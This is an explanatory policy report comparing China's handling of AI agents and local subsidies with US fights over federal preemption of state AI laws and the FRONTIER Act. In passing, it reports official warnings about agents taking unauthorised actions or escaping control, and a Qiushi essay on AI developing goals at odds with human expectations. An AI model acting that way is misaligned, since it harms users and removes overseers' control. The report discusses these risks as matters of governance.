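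On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued the main national document, their joint opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists safety and controllability among the principles, alongside nineteen uses that the three bodies want to promote. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks of agents, and repeated the 70 percent target in the next paragraph. The opinions set national policy but are not a statute.

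A binding rule on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed their personalised agents the same day. Doubao attributed the closure to a product adjustment, and some users complained about losing a long-term companion. The authorities kept to softer measures for agents that operate a computer, which raise other problems. A second draft security guide, on how agents interact, was open for comment from 29 July to 12 August.

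Baidu and other internet companies signed a pact on personal data in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November a research institute under the industry ministry led 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, in a "self-discipline convention". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that its eight commitments include better security defences and faster deployment of agents in industry. The ministry also announced tighter management of network access for devices with built-in agents, according to China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026).

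The courts may matter more to companies than the pledges do. An opinion of the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, under the official commentary developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. This duty gives agent makers a financial reason to fix unsafe defaults that no district subsidy provided.

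### What happened to the subsidies and the agent

There is no public sign that Beijing ordered a district to withdraw its offer. Local support continued, but over time it focused more on one-person companies and less on OpenClaw. *China's One-Person Economy* (Wang, 2026) reports that in September Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, was still offering such companies three years of free rent and cheap computing. The number of communities for one-person companies rose from around 90 in March to more than 800 by the end of August, according to Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026). These figures do not show how many of the companies survive or run agents safely.

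OpenClaw lost much of its appeal. By April, people who had been paid to install it were being paid to remove it and recover deleted files, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2026). *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline largely to the difficulty of setting the program up and the cost of tokens, neither of which has much to do with the warnings. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) records attacks on users in several countries, but the entry dates from February, before the subsidies, so it cannot show whether the subsidies made the problem worse.

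The use of AI agents overall kept growing. Xinhua reported in November that a survey by the Chinese research organisation Shaqiu had found 40.3 percent of Chinese enterprises using them in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024. Much of the attention OpenClaw had attracted shifted to workplace products from large Chinese companies. A researcher at a state institute told Xinhua that data leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control were still holding back large-scale deployment.

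One-person companies also faced a contradiction unrelated to OpenClaw. An entrepreneur told Xinhua that the local communications administration, a branch of the industry ministry, required proof that three responsible people had paid social insurance through his company before it could apply for a licence to provide commercial online services. Cities were paying founders to work alone, but a solo founder who needed this licence would first have to hire two people. This is a single account, but it fits the four conditions better than most of the OpenClaw case does.

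## Why Beijing lets local governments go ahead

Scholars of Chinese government offer two explanations for Beijing's tolerance of local policies such as the OpenClaw subsidies. One is that the centre allows local trials to learn from them before making a national rule. The other is that local officials compete for promotion with visible projects, and the centre tolerates the results because its own appointment system rewards them. Both can be true of the same policy, but they lead to different expectations about what happens after an accident.

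### Trials under central control

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called the Chinese practice of planned local trials "experimentation under hierarchy". Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, draw on Heilmann's work to describe the usual course of a trial:

1. A central ministry publishes guidelines that set the goal and leave many of the details open.
2. The centre assigns places to the trial or asks for volunteers. It usually chooses provinces, which then choose cities or counties.
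3. Each chosen government publishes its own action plan and carries it out. Many trials add further places in later rounds, and the average trial lasts a little over two years.
4. If the centre judges the trial a success, it names some of the places "demonstration zones" and promotes their methods elsewhere.
5. The policy becomes a national rule. If the results disappoint, the trial simply stops expanding.

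Chinese officials call this moving "from point to surface". Carbon trading, a typical case, began in five large cities and two provinces in 2011 and became national policy in 2021. The Communist Party had used the method for land reform in the 1940s, when it was too weak to impose the reform everywhere at once. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made it a regular part of policymaking in the 1980s and 1990s.

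A mayor who tries something Beijing never asked for is not yet running an experiment in Heilmann's sense, but Beijing can give permission later. Wang and Yang note that promising local ideas typically reach the central government within a year or two. In March 2026, observers therefore could not have told whether Longgang's subsidies were the first stage of an experiment or just a district spending its money.

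According to Heilmann, local trials helped China reform its economy but largely failed to provide social goods, which need active supervision by society and strict enforcement from the centre. AI safety is more like those goods than like economic reform, since much of the harm from AI can fall outside the district that gains from a growing AI company.

Later scholars have revised Heilmann's 2008 work for the Xi Jinping era. Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, add "nationwide coordinated work" as a third element, alongside model trials and their spread. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, an article in *The China Quarterly*, uses two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment to argue that pressure from the top has turned experimentation from a choice into an obligation. If that also holds for AI, local officials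 may risk more trouble with their superiors by having no AI programme than by running a careless one.

### Competition for promotion

The rival explanation starts from the Party's control over appointments. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts. On this view, provincial leaders resemble a company's division managers competing for a seat at headquarters. A leader who expects to move on in a few years has good reason to prefer projects that open quickly and that superiors can see, and to copy what the centre has already praised because that is safer than inventing something new.

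Later research has not settled how strong the link between economic growth and promotion is. Some studies confirmed it for provincial leaders, while others gave more weight to personal connections. Li and Zhou's evidence is also a limited guide to district governments in 2026, because it covers officials several ranks higher in a period that ended three decades ago.

More recent evidence suggests that the competition continues but the criteria have changed. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traces policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. Roughly 80 percent of new ideas first appeared locally, and nearly a quarter of those eventually became national pilots or directives. Adoption of a policy in other places fell by about 40 percent once the politician behind it left office, which suggests that officials had been promoting their own ideas.

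Before 2013, officials whose record of innovation was one standard deviation better were about 8 percent more likely to be promoted. After 2013 this advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one. Local governments also became twice as likely to repeat central directives word for word.

The districts' nearly identical OpenClaw drafts fit this later pattern quite well. They fit less well with Luo and colleagues' finding that cities whose leaders were close rivals were less likely to learn from each other, though the districts may have been copying Beijing's vocabulary more than one another's ideas. The data also end in 2020, so using them to explain the drafts means assuming that the same incentives still applied six years later.

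Officials who are rewarded for compliance must still choose which central message to follow. Unlike the security alerts, "AI plus" came with an adoption target. A district can report how many companies installed an agent, but it has no comparable way to report how many data leaks it prevented.

### What Wang and Yang found in 633 trials

If officials compete for promotion through trials, the trials may make policies look better to the central government than they are. Wang and Yang tested this on nearly all the central government's policy trials between 1980 and 2020. They searched a legal database for the Chinese terms for "experimentation point" and "experimental zone" and found 19,812 government documents. They grouped these into 633 trials started by 98 central ministries and commissions.

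Wang and Yang first asked whether the trial sites were typical. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, says they should be "fairly representative". For each trial, Wang and Yang compared output per person in the chosen places with output per person in the others, in the year before the trial began. In 80.7 percent of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in about half of all trials.

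Richer governments may be better able to run a complicated policy, which could justify choosing them for trials. But sites were slightly more skewed toward richer places in trials that involved a single ministry than in complex ones. Career incentives explained more of the pattern. A city joined more trials when its leader was young enough, and low enough in rank, to hope for promotion. Joining a successful trial was associated with a 22.3 percent higher chance of promotion, while joining a failed one brought no such gain. Personal ties also mattered. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the number of trials the ministry assigned to that province rose by 28.8 percent.

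Local governments worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. During a trial, a county spent about 5 percent more on the policy area concerned, and the increase was larger where leaders had more to gain. Other counties did not raise their spending in the same way when the policy went national, so the centre rolled it out without the extra money that had supported the trials.

A well-informed ministry could allow for all this. Wang and Yang tested whether ministries did by looking at counties' income from land sales, which depends partly on terrain and national interest rates. Neither affects how good the policy on trial is, yet when they doubled a trial county's land income, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Ministries apparently gave the policy some of the credit for the extra income.

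Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites than it had been inside them. Places that resembled the trial sites gained most, so national rules that ministries test in rich cities tend to suit other rich cities.

Wang and Yang's most detailed example is a reform that gave counties more control over their finances. The reform helped the first counties to join, which were mostly well off. Poorer counties did worse under it, and Wang and Yang calculate that a national version would have had no net effect. Beijing ended the trial in 2015 without extending it nationwide, which suggests that later rounds in poorer places can correct misleading early results.

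The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the three main findings that trial sites are unrepresentative, that other places do not repeat the effort made there, and that the central government misreads the results. The figures above come from the 2021 working paper, which also attributed nearly half of the skew in site selection to misaligned political incentives. According to *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026), a statistics paper that re-examines one of the trials, the published version lists possible reasons for the skew without committing to one.

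That paper also makes a case for deliberately choosing strong sites. Its example is a 2017 crop insurance trial, for which Beijing picked 13 grain-growing provinces and let them choose the counties. The chosen counties produced on average two and a half times as much grain as the others. Choosing such counties is a poor way to measure how the insurance would work in a typical county. But if the aim is to find the best way to run the scheme, experienced counties may find it sooner, and the rest can copy them.

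The same distinction matters for AI. Shenzhen has many engineers, so it is a sensible place to work out how to install an agent safely, but a bad place to learn how often an agent would delete files in an ordinary township office. Wang and Yang's results should be applied to AI with some care. Wang and Yang measured economic growth, not accidents, and their data include only trials that the central government had formally endorsed, which would exclude Longgang's subsidies.

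### Local AI laws and duplicated investment

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local laws on the AI industry in 2022. Shenzhen's law lets companies try out low-risk products for which no national or local standard exists, if the products meet advanced international standards. Shanghai's law lets city departments list minor violations that they will not punish, and requires a compliance review for high-risk products.

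Both cities have long been used to test policies. Wang and Yang name the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone and Shanghai's Pudong district as the best-known experimental zones. The two laws look like the early steps of Heilmann's sequence, but the last step is still missing. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, noted in November 2026 that China still had no national law specifically on AI. Both cities wrote their laws to promote the industry, so a national legislator could learn a good deal from them about attracting AI companies, but probably less about restraining them.

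The industry ministry is organising several cities to try out ethics reviews of AI, a vice minister said in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The central government chose the subject of this trial, and the cities are testing a check on AI instead of a subsidy for it. They will presumably want their reviews to look successful too, and a city that wants investment might count quick approval of every project as success.

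Investment in AI looks much less like an experiment. An experiment needs some places that do not take part, for comparison. If every province builds the same computing centres, nobody learns much about whether they were a good idea. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to build up industries in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The next month an NDRC official said that China would avoid disorderly competition and a headlong rush into AI. The duplication Xi complained about is almost exactly what the promotion account predicts.

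Local governments kept offering support despite the warnings. Headlines in the business magazine Caijing reported a new round of local AI subsidies in July 2026, and local five-year plans focused on "AI plus" in September. In principle, a province can satisfy both central messages by using AI widely and renting the computing power from elsewhere. But a new data centre is a much more visible sign of loyalty to "AI plus" than a rental contract.

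Luo and colleagues estimate that such loyalty in other industries has cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output, because industrial policies set from the top were 18 to 22 percent less well matched to the local economy. Some provinces with little wind, for example, built wind farms because the central government had called for them. Central pressure can therefore produce the duplication that central leaders complain about, even when local officials do what they are told.

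### Face recognition

Local police forces in China bought face-recognition systems for years before the country had national rules specifically for the technology. Those rules took effect on 1 June 2025. They require organisations that scan faces to have a specific purpose and a real need, and generally forbid them from making a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work. Cameras that recognise faces in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with signs.

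In most cases, the central government's restrictions do not contradict local police purchases of these systems. The police buy them for public security, which the rules accept as a purpose, while the restrictions mainly affect businesses such as shops, hotels and property managers.

Face recognition is also a weak test of the two accounts because it fits both. Local police may have tried the technology first, with the centre regulating it once it understood the risks, or police chiefs may have bought cameras because cameras and arrests are easy to count. A simpler explanation is that central leaders wanted the police to have the technology all along. The Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of policing nationally, issued the 2025 rules together with the internet regulator.

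### When a local trial goes wrong

The two accounts differ most clearly over failure. If Beijing is running experiments, it should notice trouble early and correct it quietly. Wang and Yang found that unsuccessful trials usually end this way. About 46 percent of trials never became national policy, and Beijing explicitly cancelled few of those. The crop insurance trial, for example, stopped after two rounds.

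Officials competing for promotion have a strong incentive to hide problems. Beijing then learns of them late, when the harm is already large, and reacts with a national campaign. Officials who gain from rapid compliance will carry out the campaign as eagerly as they carried out the original policy, so they may shut down careful companies along with reckless ones.

Online lending between individuals followed this second course. In 2014 several Chinese cities, including Shenzhen and Shanghai, published policies to support internet finance. One large platform, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud that took money from about 900,000 people. Regulators began a national clean-up in 2016 and had closed every such lending platform by November 2020. This case involved finance rather than AI, but it shows that a late, sweeping reaction can follow local support for an industry within a few years.

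Beijing's response to OpenClaw has so far been closer to quiet correction, with guidance instead of a general ban. However, this was an easy test, because interest in the agent faded without a disaster that might have forced it to go further. There is no clear case yet of a local AI programme causing serious harm and setting off a national campaign.

Until something goes badly wrong, outsiders can hardly tell whether officials are quietly correcting failures or concealing them, because officials say little in either case. The difference is whether the ministry in Beijing knows about the failures. That depends on who has to report an incident and whether the report goes through a local government that would rather not send it.

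### The plans of November 2026

The NDRC addressed part of this problem on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the agency's innovation department, said at a press conference that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, National Business Daily reported. On 31 July, the agency had already promised faster legislation, according to IT Home, a technology news site. Wang also announced safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and regular reviews to change rules that no longer fit. Wang said the government would also push companies to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.

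Alongside these restrictions, Wang promised more room for trial and error. The NDRC will support "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI products under supervision. The sandboxes will have procedures for entering and leaving, and plans for containing risks. New rules will come with transition periods, and government departments will be encouraged to recognise one another's checks.

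Sandboxes with written rules would remove some of the ambiguity around local trials because companies would know whether they had permission. Exit procedures would also let officials end a trial without admitting a scandal. But the sandboxes could reproduce the problems that Wang and Yang found if local governments run them and officials' promotions depend on the sandboxes' success. Incident reports would help most if companies sent them directly to a central body, but Wang Ruomeng did not say who would receive them.

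At the same press conference, Wang described how the agency would expand "AI plus", using a version of the old phrase about points and surfaces. In Caijing's account, the "points" are single uses, such as mining and disaster relief. The "lines" are whole industries, such as manufacturing and health care, where the state is building test bases. The "surface" is a national system of policies to support adoption. The trials in this scheme are meant to spread AI, with little attention to whether a given use should spread at all.

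Later that month, an essay in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, took a darker tone, warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out that the essay did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Although the essay gave district officials a reason to worry about AI, it contained no instruction to stop subsidising it.

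## When federal law overrides state AI law

Overriding a state AI law takes either a federal law that displaces it or a court ruling that it violates the US Constitution. No federal official can revoke one by order, whereas China's State Council can revoke a district's subsidy. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed several measures to displace state AI laws. None became law, so the Trump administration tried to achieve the same result with existing laws.

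### How preemption works

Congress can displace state law openly, in the text of a statute, or by implication. Field and conflict preemption are the two implied kinds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces | A federal act forbids states to make AI developers report safety incidents |
| Field preemption | Federal rules cover a subject so fully that a court infers Congress left no room for state ones | Congress creates a complete licensing system for training frontier models, and a court strikes down a state licence with the same conditions |
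| Conflict preemption | Nobody can obey both laws, or the state law is an obstacle to the federal law's purpose | A federal law aims to get AI security tools to hospitals quickly, and a state makes developers wait a year before release |
| Floor | Federal law sets a minimum, and stricter state law stands | Developers must report an incident within 15 days, but a state may demand a report within 72 hours |
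| Ceiling | Federal law sets a maximum, and stricter state law falls | Developers have 15 days to report, even in a state that wants reports sooner |
| Savings clause | A provision lists the state laws that the statute leaves in force | A federal act on AI developers leaves states free to protect children from chatbots |

One federal statute can combine several of these approaches. It might set a ceiling for safety audits and a floor for incident reports, and include a savings clause that preserves state AI laws on schools.

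Implied preemption leaves judges much more to decide. The developers in the table's third example could obey both laws by waiting a year, so a court would have to determine what Congress was trying to achieve and how much the delay interfered with that goal. Courts have often assumed that Congress did not mean to displace state laws in areas that states traditionally regulate, such as health and consumer protection. States would say that most of their AI laws fall in those areas.

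### Challenges that need no federal statute

Courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with no federal law. They infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has not legislated. In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt expects the Justice Department to argue that AI development is inherently interstate, so a California rule in practice governs companies everywhere. Judges weigh such burdens case by case, and Manatt notes that they often defer to states that act for safety or consumer protection. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

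The federal government can also challenge state AI laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It can argue that a model's outputs are speech, and that a state controls or compels a company's expression when it forbids discriminatory outputs or demands safety disclosures. States can answer that they regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. Manatt considers neither question close to settled.

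Whether Congress can revive a state AI law that a court has blocked depends on the court's reason. If the court found that a federal statute preempts the state law, Congress can amend the statute to allow it. Congress can also authorise a state law that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much. It cannot authorise a violation of the First Amendment, which also binds the federal government. A ruling that California may not force developers to publish their safety plans would therefore threaten any federal law with the same requirement.

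Manatt also expects the government to argue that the computing thresholds in state laws are arbitrary. That argument has become awkward because the leading federal bills use the same threshold as the state laws, 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

### Can a president remove state AI laws?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three complaints about state AI laws: they form a patchwork of 50 regimes, some force companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and some reach beyond state borders. It gave several officials tasks:

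- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones.
- The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state AI laws.
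- Two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress.

The order also tied some federal money to states' AI policies. None of these tasks removes a state law, and the claim that a president can remove one depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and some executive orders have the force of law because the president issues them under a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. No statute gives the president a general power over state AI laws, however, and Manatt calls the order a statement of intent. The order's wording also suggests that it does not itself preempt state laws. It instructs officials to act "consistent with applicable law" and calls on Congress to pass a statute preempting state laws, which would be unnecessary if the order had already done so.

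A defender of the claim could argue that the president doesn't need new law because existing federal law already conflicts with the state rules. The task force was created to make this argument in court. It may be right about a particular provision of a state law, but by late November 2026 it had not won a ruling on that basis. The "patchwork" complaint adds little to the argument, because state laws don't conflict with federal law just by differing from one another, though fifty different laws may be expensive to follow.

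Federal agencies might create a conflict by making new rules. A valid federal regulation can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make it. Congress passed both commissions' main statutes long before anyone sold AI models, so each commission would have to show that its existing powers cover such a rule.

Even a victory in court would have limited effect, because the judge, not the president, decides which provisions to strike down, and a ruling against Colorado leaves California's law in place. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a privacy group in Washington, counts AI legislation of some kind in more than half the states. A president can therefore start lawsuits, direct agencies and ask Congress to act, but cannot remove the laws. Manatt warns that a company that stops complying with a state law in the meantime is betting on litigation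 that could take years.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC missed its deadline of March 2026. On 1 July its members voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement, which the FTC (2026) announced as a response to AI companies that may be manipulating their systems' answers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

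1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to answer accurately and do what the user wants.
2. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other aim deceives those consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices.
3. A company cannot excuse the deception by saying that it was trying to comply with state law.
4. A state law that requires a company to deceive consumers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law displaces it to the extent of the conflict.

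A model's ordinary mistakes do not count as deception under this theory, but a company is not allowed to mislead people about how often the model makes them.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act. The executive order had attacked the original 2024 version, which Colorado replaced in May 2026 with a law based largely on giving people notice. The FTC argues that the new version may still make a developer liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. A company that sells a hiring tool might then adjust the tool's rankings to protect itself, and employers would not know that the rankings reflected anything besides applicants' merits.

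The argument is weakest at its last step, because a law that makes a company change its rankings does not make it hide the change. The FTC concedes in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. A company that adjusts its tool and clearly tells the employer can obey both Colorado and the FTC. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could instead argue obstacle preemption, on the grounds that laws like Colorado's push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That is a much looser kind of conflict, and a court would have to accept the FTC's broad view of what distorts an answer.

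EPIC asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argued that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, and that an agency may not use a policy statement to do what Congress had tried and failed to do. It also disputed the statement's account of what consumers expect, arguing that a reasonable person assumes a company follows the law and does not discriminate, so a developer that complies with a state civil rights law misleads nobody. EPIC added that Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, and that the FTC had found that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid injured consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people, with a poorly tested face-recognition system. EPIC therefore argued that a company that ignores a state law against biased AI is more likely to break federal law than one that follows it.

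EPIC's first argument is slightly overstated, because the FTC's statement does not need to preempt anything if Section 5, which Congress passed, already conflicts with a state law. EPIC's argument that no such conflict exists is stronger. Its point about consumers is only partly convincing, because an employer can expect a hiring tool to be lawful without knowing how the developer changed the rankings. But disclosure would solve that problem without displacing Colorado's law.

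The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued instead that the First Amendment does not let the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the statement's vague terms would make it easy for officials to put improper pressure on developers. The administration would thus face the same kind of free-speech argument it hoped to use against the states.

The FTC had not adopted a final version of its statement by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, still called it proposed. Companies would learn from a final statement how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5, but a court would still have to decide whether Section 5 displaces any state law.

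The proposal is nevertheless the closest the federal government has come to sending AI developers a signal that contradicts a state's. If the FTC adopts it, a developer could face a federal inquiry over a change it made to avoid liability in Colorado. Whether the developer could satisfy both governments would depend on what counts as adequate disclosure, which the proposal leaves unclear. The FTC says a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Arnold & Porter could not tell whether a company would be safe if it simply announced that its outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law.

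### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle most of these questions with a short statute, and its members have tried to write one since 2025. The first and broadest attempt was a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Opposition came from both parties, and EPIC cites a letter against the moratorium from seventeen Republican governors.

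In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House of Representatives looked for a way to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, StateScoop reported. They gave up in early December, and the president signed his executive order about a week later. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework contained only recommendations and did not change anyone's legal duties.

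All these proposals would have taken power from the states while putting few duties on AI companies. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June 2026, offered preemption in exchange for more duties on the companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

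Their draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside verification. Most of these duties came from state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, though some were weaker. For example, the draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt all three states' laws.

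The draft could also have overridden other state laws. It left states in charge of how companies offer and use AI, but many state laws do not separate development from use. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of chatbots. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a rule that in practice forced the company to retrain the underlying model might count as regulating development. The company would then have had an incentive to describe every required change as training.

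Progressives in Massachusetts criticised Trahan for agreeing to the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Industry, labour and civil society groups also opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's main parts as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

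Section 9(b) of a new bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerned with catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, how outsiders audit them and which incidents they report. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

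A savings clause then protects four groups of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for those who deploy or use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers in building, testing or releasing models
- protections for minors
- rules for state governments' own purchases and use of AI

The executive order had also directed the White House advisers to leave child protection and state purchasing alone, so the administration and the bill's sponsors agreed on at least those two points.

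The bill is narrower in scope than the June draft, but Section 9 would last longer because it has no three-year limit. The word "new" in the bill's key phrase is ambiguous. It could mean duties that a state creates after the federal act passes, which would spare California's existing law. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the summary, since Congress never voted on it.

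States could still help enforce the federal act. A state attorney general who opted in could receive developers' audit reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

A more serious problem is that states could lose their rules before the federal ones are ready. The bill gives a new federal official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans and the rules for licensing outside verifiers, but it does not delay the preemption. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, raised this objection while praising the bill in *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

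Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state laws by setting a uniform national standard, according to his office. His co-sponsor, Trahan, has since moved away from uniformity. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised version that calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill as introduced went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no vote on it.

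### A stricter state audit under each version

Audits are the clearest example of how the July text differs from Trahan's later outline. The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Suppose a state wants an audit every six months.

Under the July text, the state could not enforce its six-month audit rule, because the audit is an extra duty on a developer in one of the listed areas and no exception in the savings clause covers it. The developer would have to be audited only once a year. State officials could not order another audit if they thought a model had changed dangerously since the last one, but they could still sue if the developer broke the federal act.

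If federal law set only a floor, the state's rule would stand and the developer would need two audits a year. One of them could presumably also satisfy the federal requirement, if the auditor and the questions met federal standards. Because the developer sells the same model across the country, people in other states would benefit from the second audit too. Companies dislike floors because the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone.

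Other state rules would be harder to classify:

| State rule | Ceiling (July text) | Floor (Trahan's outline) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every six months | Falls | Stands |
| Audit every two years | Falls | Gives way to the annual federal audit |
| Audit every two years, in which the auditor must also try to make the model misbehave | Falls | Unclear: the audit is rarer but more thorough |
| Yearly bias check for banks that use AI to score customers | Stands, because it applies to deployers | Stands |

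The third rule shows that a floor leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective" when it is stricter in one way and laxer in another. If a court decides, developers may wait years for an answer and would be wise to prepare for both audits. If a federal official decides, an administration hostile to state regulation could turn the floor into something close to a ceiling.

Where the two rules differ only in strictness, neither version would leave the developer with contradictory signals.

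### Washington turns towards oversight

The administration said the president's December 2025 order was meant to lift burdens from AI companies. But six months later, days before the Great American AI Act came out, the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Mitchell, in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, reports that the order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a model before its release. The reviews concern national security and cybersecurity. A voluntary review cannot preempt a state law that requires a test, since a company can take part in the review and still comply with the state law.

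The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding each time. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds.

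The Justice Department changed course as well. Its task force under the 2025 order was set up only to challenge state AI laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a second task force, created in November 2026, that coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. The second task force is also the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. It does not replace the first, so the department can prosecute the misuse of AI while challenging state laws that aim to prevent that misuse.

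By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of these proposals, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

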